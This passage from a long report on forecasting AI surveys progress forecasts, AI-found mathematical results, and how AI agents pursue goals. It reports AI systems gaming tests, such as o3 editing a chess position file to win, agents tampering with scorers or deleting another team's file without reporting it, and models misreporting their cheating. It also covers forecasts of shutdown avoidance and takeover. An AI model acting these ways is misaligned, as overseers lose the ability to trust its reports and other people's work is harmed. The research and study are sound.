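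Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, with no estimates in hours. In each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had an 80 per cent chance of managing in 2026 and a harder one with a 20 per cent chance. She scored them in August, with considerable help from two AI systems, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Mathematics was well ahead. Several systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, although it was unclear whether they could write up the results well enough for a top journal. She found no clear case of an AI system organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a wedding for 100 guests was a long way off. Few people would guess from how hard humans find these tasks that AI would manage the mathematics before the party. Overall,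 she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

Kokotajlo and colleagues erred in the other direction and predicted faster progress than has occurred. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 with dated predictions, which they have graded several times. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months.

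Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. The overall grade also depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75 per cent, largely because seven of them concern computing power.

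By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It judged the section on mid-2026 less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects into a national effort and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. In one survey, public concern about AI had barely grown. The group could have graded its own forecasts generously, but many of the predictions were specific enough for others to check. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined.

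The group's forecasts of what comes next have moved back and forth:

- In December 2025 a new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their old one had, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).
- In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
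- In August the dates hardly changed. Three ways of extrapolating, from time horizons, from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar answers, which the group found somewhat encouraging.
- In November all the forecasters said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. With that, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

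METR prompted the last change by estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model. So the agreement between the three methods in August was poor evidence that any of them was right.

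Outsiders can't fully check the new estimate either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Judgement or a straight line

Since 2022, forecasters have most often underestimated AI progress, but some have overestimated it. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures. Respondents to another survey expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

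Grace and colleagues mention a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude extrapolation did. With AI, the result depends on which trend one extrapolates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives LEAP's forecasts of the longest task that AI would, by the end of 2026, be able to complete 80 per cent of the time. The record at the time of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters.

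If nine months of the year remained, a doubling every seven months would give about 3.7 hours, close to both groups' forecasts, while a doubling every 131 days would give about 6.4 hours. AI passed three hours in April, and in October Todd thought his forecast of six was on track. Someone who had extended the recent trend would therefore have been more accurate than both groups. Todd says his earlier forecasts were too low because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often settled on a number halfway between the two trends.

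Choosing the recent trend was a judgement, though, and it looks obvious only in hindsight. Forecasters also can't draw a straight line through results for anything that nobody has scored repeatedly, such as weddings. For yes-or-no questions, Alexander cites an analysis in which the combined forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus clearly beat a formula based only on how often an event had happened before. The advantage was about 30 per cent smaller on the 56 questions about AI than on all 1,373 questions.

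### Forecasts of what a system will do

Almost all of these forecasts give a date when AI will pass a human level of performance, and hardly any describe how it will behave afterwards. Grace and colleagues did ask about the period after AI overtakes people, but they asked about ability. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of overtaking them. A payroll company that knew in 2016 exactly when AI would learn to write Python still would not have known whether it would repair a fault or hide it.

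Forecasters may not agree on what it would mean for AI to beat a human score. LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predicting events, and the superforecasters' median answer was 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of them thought this would mean little, because the human score dates from 2024, many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, and researchers test so many systems that one could beat the score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this view, but the objections are sensible.

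*AI 2027* includes a few predictions about behaviour. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected that in late 2025 their fictional Agent-1 would tell researchers what they wanted to hear and, in a few staged tests, hide evidence that it had failed. They also expected that, unless users provoked them, AI systems in ordinary use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. The AI Futures Project later judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, but noted the "MechaHitler" episode involving xAI's chatbot Grok, which users had partly provoked, as a possible exception. It did not separately assess the predictions about flattery and hidden failures. Agent-1 was not superhuman at this stage, and the forecasters based their predictions on how developers train such systems, not on what a human expert would do.

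Other forecasts about behaviour have yet to resolve. Cotra suggests that once AI agents can reliably do two weeks' work, some could act as managers and divide projects of any size among the rest, much as a company does. She doubts that this will fully work, because human teams rely on an unwritten, shared sense of the project. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Forecasts that something could happen are hard to score, because they aren't wrong if it never happens.

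## Whether mathematicians could have foreseen the solutions machines found

AI researchers misjudged when machines would solve open problems in mathematics, but a specialist in one of those problems could still have known which way the answer would go and what kind of argument would settle it. Open problems are a good test of this because no expert has solved them, so an AI system can't repeat an expert's solution. After a machine solves one, specialists can also say what they had expected and how long they took to understand the solution.

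### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one-unit spacing gives nearly $2n$ such pairs, because each point inside the grid has four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found more pairs by using a longer distance. Since $1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2 = 65$, a grid point far from the edge has 16 others at a distance of $\sqrt{65}$. You reach them by going 1 step along one axis and 8 along the other, or 4 and 7. If you shrink the grid until $\sqrt{65}$ becomes one unit, you have nearly $8n$ pairs. The number 65 is $5 \times 13$, and multiplying it by 17 doubles the number of neighbours to 32. But the distance grows too, so you need a larger grid to keep most points far from the edge. Grids of this kind give about

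$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a positive constant. As $n$ grows, the exponent falls back towards 1, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit, roughly $n^{4/3}$, dates from 1984.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a simplified version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, with comments from each of the nine. They write that most experts had probably believed the conjecture was true. Noga Alon thinks it is fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

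A grid point $(a, b)$ can be written as the complex number $a + bi$, so Erdős's grid consists of the "whole numbers" of a simple number system. The model's construction used richer systems, in which each whole number has $f$ complex coordinates instead of one, so the whole numbers form a grid in a space of many dimensions. The construction takes the grid points in a limited region of that space and keeps only one complex coordinate of each, which gives points in the plane.

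In the systems the model chose, a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in every coordinate. Adding such a number to a grid point therefore moves each coordinate by one unit. The new point is one unit from the old one on the flat sheet, and it is still in the region unless the old point was near the boundary.

As $f$ increases, there are at most $A^f$ points and at least $\tfrac12 (AB)^f$ pairs, where $A$ and $B$ stay fixed and $B$ is greater than 1. So

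$$\text{pairs} \;\ge\; \tfrac12 (AB)^f \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, n^{\,1 + \log B/\log A},$$

and the exponent no longer falls back to 1. If $A$ were 10 and $B$ were 2, for example, a thousand points would have at least 4,000 pairs and a million points at least 32 million.

Keeping $B$ above 1 is difficult because richer number systems tend to have sparser grids. Golod and Shafarevich had long ago found an infinite sequence of systems in which the grid stays dense enough. Other mathematicians had shown how to make chosen primes split into many factors in such systems, which supplies the numbers of size 1.

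In the simplified proof the exponent is only about $1 + 6 \times 10^{-38}$, so $n$ needs about $10^{37}$ digits before the formula gives even $2n$ pairs. Nobody could have noticed so small a gain by drawing points or running a computer search. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) soon raised the exponent to 1.014.

### Why nobody had found it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, had listed this problem among the ten best a month earlier. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of them eventually, but not so soon. In his comments for Alon and colleagues, he says a mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove it, persist with richer number systems, and know enough number theory to finish. If one specialist in five met each condition, independently of the others, one in 625 would meet all four.

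Will Sawin explains why the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid looked unpromising. It picks one richer system and lets the region grow. This gives exactly Erdős's bound for every choice of system, so nothing suggests that changing the system helps. The model instead kept the region fixed and let the system grow.

Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Like a Go professional considering move 37, he had good reasons to reject an option he could see.

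Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints can be written in $k$ bits (yes-or-no answers) and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t,$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible sequences. Twenty bits would mean about a million sequences, and forty about a trillion. Gowers thinks a fairly short set might be enough here, starting with "look for a counterexample". That sounds like a single bit, but he would count it as more, because he had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. Someone who gives it a 5 per cent chance of being false learns $\log_2(1/0.05) \approx 4.3$ bits from the hint.

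Melanie Matchett Wood goes further, believing that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and spent as long on it as they spent studying the model's proof. Nobody can test this now, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. But even on Wood's account, the experts had no particular reason to start looking, so they would not have predicted the solution even though they could have found it.

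Familiarity with the model might have helped people foresee the result more than expertise in geometry. Arul Shankar read the model's written reasoning and found that a large majority of it was an attempt to build a counterexample. If the model usually works this way, someone who knew that could have guessed that it would try to disprove beliefs that mathematicians had rarely questioned. However, one piece of reasoning is not enough to show that the model usually does this.

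The solution was easy to follow once it existed. Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. Victor Wang says the simplified argument takes a few pages and assumes at most about a year of graduate number theory. Shankar calls it a very "human" proof, though an extremely ingenious one. The mathematicians' version is simpler than the model's because Sawin saw that one prime was enough where the model had used many.

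### A counterexample to check by hand

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to move each point of a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volumes near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the entire map. Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes 87 years of partial results, failed proofs and retractions.

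On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's Claude Fable model. It sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to $(u, v, w)$, where

$$\begin{aligned} u &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\ v &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\ w &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z. \end{aligned}$$

The determinant is $-2$ everywhere. But the map sends the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. It has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to three different points.

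A patient reader can confirm this by hand, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short code for checking it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that computer-checked verifications appeared the same day.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. Each of the map's three formulas has 120 possible terms of degree 7 or less. If the coefficients are whole numbers from $-12$ to 12, there are $25^{360}$ maps to try, a number with more than 500 digits.

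Mathematicians could therefore be certain of the answer before they knew where it came from. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen later found simple properties that explain which products of $x$, $y$ and $z$ appear in the formulas, but they could not explain the coefficients.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody was surprised that the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be true. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes below any number $x$ is close to a standard estimate, with an error not much larger than $\sqrt{x}$. For example, there are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and the estimate is only about 3,100 too high. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, recalls the hypothesis as a statement that everyone believed but nobody could prove. Mathematicians had already derived hundreds of results that depend on it.

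The timing was harder to foresee. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, although Claude had advanced a related problem. A clearer warning came by October, when AI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Human experts were able to work through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

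On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It covers the full hypothesis and a more general one, and consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that he had also tried to produce a version for people, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

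Early reactions from specialists, collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), suggest that the proof uses familiar mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and at first look Tao saw much of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry in it, both large, established areas. Alpöge had also guided Claude for months, so the machine did not work alone. But knowing which areas a proof draws on is not enough to understand how it works. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a specialist in computer-checked proofs, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

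### Unforeseen is not the same as incomprehensible

A solution is unforeseen if specialists didn't expect it, hard to follow if they need a lot of time or help to understand it, and impossible to follow if no amount of either would be enough. The unit distance construction was unforeseen, but the right specialist could follow it quickly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very hard to follow, although it gave the answer everyone expected.

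Nobody has shown that any of these results is impossible to follow. The Riemann proof was about two weeks old at the start of December, and a first proof can be far longer than it needs to be. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. His proof had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages 25 years later. People also produce enormous proofs without machines, such as the classification of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups, which fills well over 10,000 journal pages.

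The Riemann proof also uses no unfamiliar rules of reasoning. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof's main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A very long argument built from accepted steps would not be enough for strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent relies on facts that people don't know.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so one that nobody understands shouldn't be called a proof. This matters little to someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it matters more for prediction, because mathematicians who don't know why the proof works can't easily tell which other problems the same ideas would solve.

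### Which problems would fall

Famous cases are a poor sample, so the best broad evidence is OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given a model about 4,000 open problems. The manuscripts concern 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

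*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved (about 6 per cent of those it tried) and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

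A forecast that every problem would remain unsolved would have been right for about 91 per cent of them, but it would not have identified any that the model solved. A better forecast would require knowing what the solved problems had in common. Litt guesses from the unit distance problem that the people working on a problem may have settled on a wrong belief about the answer, or that the solution may need ideas from a field few of them know. Specialists could rate all 4,000 problems on both points and check whether the model solved more of those with high ratings. They would need to rate the problems without knowing the results, and they would learn more if they could see the failed attempts. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

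Only 21 per cent of the October results were counterexamples, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved, so the plausible guess that machines would mainly find counterexamples did poorly. When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be over for mathematicians. He was relieved the next morning to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a machine might find one by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. But he doubted that his relief would last, and in the same comments he bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to explain away as easier than expected. That was a good forecast of the results, although he couldn't have named the methods.

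Specialists sometimes did foresee the method. Tristan Buckmaster posted progress he had made with Alpöge on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, only hours before OpenAI announced a solution in September. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the two were building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. People working on that programme presumably had a much better idea of what a solution would look like than Erdős's followers did.

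In the cases that specialists have examined closely, the machines have mostly combined known techniques in new ways. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said of the unit distance proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. But proofs that use familiar methods are the easiest to examine, so they are probably over-represented in these cases.

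News coverage also makes machines look more surprising than they usually are, because a machine that overturns an 80-year-old belief gets headlines while one that confirms a minor conjecture by the expected method doesn't. Failures get even less attention. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. According to The Washington Post, mathematicians have started their own project, First Proof, to test how good the technology is.

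### Checking and finding

A proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and ten moves look plausible at each. Someone searching blindly faces $10^{20}$ possible sequences, but someone checking the finished proof has only 20 steps to examine. Good mathematicians don't search blindly, but unlike a checker, they still have to choose which moves to try.

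Computers make the difference larger. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, as Anthropic notes. According to Sutherland, one independent program checked the complete file of the Riemann proof in under 28 minutes.

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means? Does the code run without errors? Does it prove that exact statement? Could it be exploiting a fault in Lean? The third question matters because a proof can depend on a changed definition. If someone redefined the function in the Riemann hypothesis to make the claim trivial, every step could be valid without proving the actual hypothesis.

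The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions in the proof's favour. Experts had vetted the formal statement beforehand, dozens of people ran the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that statement. Several checking programs accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability. This last precaution was sensible because AI models had recently become very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers, as Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains.

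A computer check of a proof applies only to the version that was checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof can be correct even if the written one is wrong, so a person who studies the written proof may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

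Ordinary written proofs take longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same general hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

Many fields have nothing like Lean. The payroll company can at least run its tests on a repair that no engineer would have thought of. But if the AI system advised it to close an office, no set of rules would determine whether that was right, the effects might take years to appear, and the directors would never see what would have happened if they had kept it open. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. In mathematics a computer can check the proof, but the directors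 could judge the advice only by the system's arguments and its record on earlier decisions.

This matters more when an idea is slow or expensive to test. A chemist can try an unexpected catalyst in a week without knowing how the system found it, but a central bank that follows unexpected advice on interest rates can't repeat the year with different rates.

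## Whether the means can be foreseen when the goal is known

Checking that an AI system has reached its goal can miss most of what it did to get there. Suppose the payroll company tells its system to make sure everyone gets the right pay on Friday, and everyone does. The system may have repaired the program, or it may have sent every employee's bank details to an outside payment service, which the payslips wouldn't show. A forecast of correct pay would have been right in both cases.

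Yampolskiy, who thinks AI can never be completely safe, argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority are unsafe, mostly because of their side effects.

We can't infer how likely a system is to take a bad route from how many bad routes exist. Most of the possible ways to walk to the station cross other people's gardens, but commuters keep to the pavement. The argument does establish that the goal alone won't prevent a system from taking a bad route. If the instruction mentions only Friday's wages, giving away the bank details satisfies it as well as a repair does. People can measure how often AI systems take such routes.

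### Winning by editing the board

*Specification gaming* means meeting the stated measure of success in a way that the person who set the task didn't intend. Researchers also call it reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

The research group Palisade told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, which they had no hope of beating by normal play. The computer stored the position in a file that the models could change. A program that reads the position from such a file can't check whether the pieces got there legally. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 per cent of its runs and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36 per cent of 123 runs.

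Everyone knew the goal here, but a chess expert would still have got both the means and the result wrong. Knowing that Stockfish is far stronger than the models, the expert would have predicted that they would lose. Carlsen could count on his phone to make only legal moves because its chess program had no other way to act. A language model with access to the computer's files can act in other ways, so someone who knew nothing about chess but had read the list of permissions might have made a better forecast.

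These models would probably cheat less often at work than they did in the experiment, because the experimental task couldn't be completed honestly, and most employers set tasks that can be done.

### Same tasks, different means

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for harmful behaviour, published results for more ordinary tasks in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and didn't report it.

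| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models had the same tasks, so the stated goals can't explain why one cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. Someone who knew only the tasks would have had to make the same forecast for every model. A forecast of 30 per cent would have been wrong by about 30 percentage points for both the model that cheated most and the one that cheated least. Knowing which model was being tested would have improved the forecast far more than knowing the goal.

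Some of the strongest models in the table cheated least, which also counts against a simple version of the worry about capable systems. Their developers may have worked harder to prevent cheating. Stronger models may also hide their cheating better or detect when they are being tested, in which case the low figures understate how much they cheat. The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of models with similar rates means little. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

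Even the lowest rate isn't negligible for a company that uses a system often. If each job carries an independent 0.8 per cent risk, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 100 jobs is

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

The rates depend on the tasks and on what counts as cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find hidden text within set limits. AISI counted as cheating any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent, with the same number of runs for each model.

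Systems don't reliably report what they did when asked afterwards. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The agent that deleted the other team's file may also have misunderstood the rules. A system can take a surprising route out of ignorance as easily as out of cleverness, and an employer would need a different remedy for each.

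### Whether more capable systems need closer prediction

In an essay for a contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than aligning them with people's values, because nobody can know that a system is aligned without knowing what it will work towards. They consider the reply that it is enough to know that AlphaGo's goal is to win. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every move, but ask how anyone would know the goal.

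They argue that if a "goal" is just a summary of what a system tends to do, one has to predict the system's behaviour before one can state its goal. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. For example, a robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze might start painting the ground once it has access to red paint. Engineers could avoid both problems by writing the goal directly into the system, but nobody knows how to do this with systems trained the way today's are.

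The objection to learned goals is strong, and the payroll system that learns only to pass its tests also illustrates it. The objection to summaries of behaviour is weaker. People who have watched a few rabbits eat carrots can predict, without circular reasoning, that the next rabbit will eat one too, as long as it is similar enough.

A related essay, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, argues that predictions also have to become more precise as systems improve. The argument goes roughly like this:

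1. A more capable agent has a better model of its surroundings, which makes its actions harder to predict.
2. People therefore have to rely on predicting its goal.
3. The goal it learns will usually differ a little from the one they intended.
4. If an agent pursues a slightly wrong goal hard enough, it eventually does more harm than good.
5. A more capable agent can pursue its goal harder, so a smaller error is enough to cause harm.

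The essay supports the first step with a proof much like Yampolskiy's, based on how well each agent models the world. But a poor model can still be good enough on a particular point. Finney's butterfly, for example, knows only to avoid large animals.

The last two steps are more important, and a small example shows when they hold. Suppose the payroll system gets credit for each mistake it finds in employees' details, and finds them by asking employees to check. If it sends each employee $x$ requests a month, the mistakes it finds are worth $x$ to the company, but the interruptions cost $ex^2$, which the system ignores. The true value of its work is

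$$V(x) = x - ex^2,$$

where $e$ measures how much the system's goal leaves out. If $e = 0.1$, five requests a month are worth 2.5, ten are worth nothing, and twenty do 20 units of damage. A system that always sends as many requests as it can, up to a maximum of $X$, avoids doing net harm only if $e \le 1/X$. If the next version can send ten times as many, the company can tolerate only a tenth of the error.

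The conclusion depends on how the harm grows. If the harm from interruptions is $ex$ instead of $ex^2$, the true value is $(1-e)x$. A more capable system is then always more useful as long as $e$ is less than 1, and nobody needs to know its goal more precisely. The essay cites a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that gives conditions under which pursuing an incomplete goal leads to unlimited harm. Each real task has to be checked separately to see whether it meets such conditions.

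The danger also depends on the system being free to pursue its goal as far as it can. A limit of five requests a month would remove the danger however capable the system became, provided the system couldn't change the limit. Letting the company correct the goal after the first complaints might also remove it. According to the essay, however, people who correct a goal repeatedly still have to predict whether each new version is right. That is true, but much rougher predictions are enough if people see the harm early and can undo it. The argument is therefore strongest for open-ended goals and for damage that people would notice too late. Even in those cases, people may still be able to predict the goal approximately, a point conceded in the essay.

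Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no simple procedure could establish with certainty that a highly intelligent system is safe. If one existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn what it would decide before weighing the reasons, which they think is impossible. They admit that this doesn't rule out probable predictions, since a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it through. But for something as dangerous as advanced AI, they want a proven margin of error, and they know of no method that provides one.

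They also overlook results that don't depend on what the system decides. A prisoner in a locked cell can confidently predict that he will still be there tomorrow, even if he hasn't decided whether to try the door.

### Forecasting from a system's own record

A system's past behaviour is the most direct evidence of how it will behave, and developers can use it without taking a human expert as a model. The main difficulty is that developers can test a system far less than the public will use it. If 1,000 test prompts produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 dangerous answers per million prompts.

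Language models choose their answers partly at random, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer once might produce a harmful one on another try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour. This gives more information than recording a single answer. For one specific answer, researchers can calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

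They then look at how the worst prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log(-\log p_n) \approx \alpha + \beta \log n,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it.

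In practice the formula means that every tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks the logarithm of $p_n$ by the same factor. In this made-up example, the factor is one half:

| Number of prompts | Typical risk from the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably see nothing wrong, but if they measured the probabilities in the first two rows, they could calculate the other two and would know that a problem was likely at 100,000.

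Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. A factor of ten is a generous margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as a success if the truth is 1 in 100. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The method underestimated 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

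They also forecast whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere, depending on the role its instructions gave it. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were multiple choice, and a model may act differently on a real task with no list of options.

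To use the method, someone also has to specify which behaviour to look for. A forecast of how often a system will reveal a recipe doesn't cover a trick that no one has imagined. The payroll company could partly solve this by counting results instead of methods. If it records every run in which an employee disappears from the database, it will catch deletions by any route, but someone still has to think of checking for missing employees.

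### When the record stops being a guide

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and always drew the later prompts from the same source as the test prompts. They point out that real users may find new uses for a model and that attackers adapt to it.

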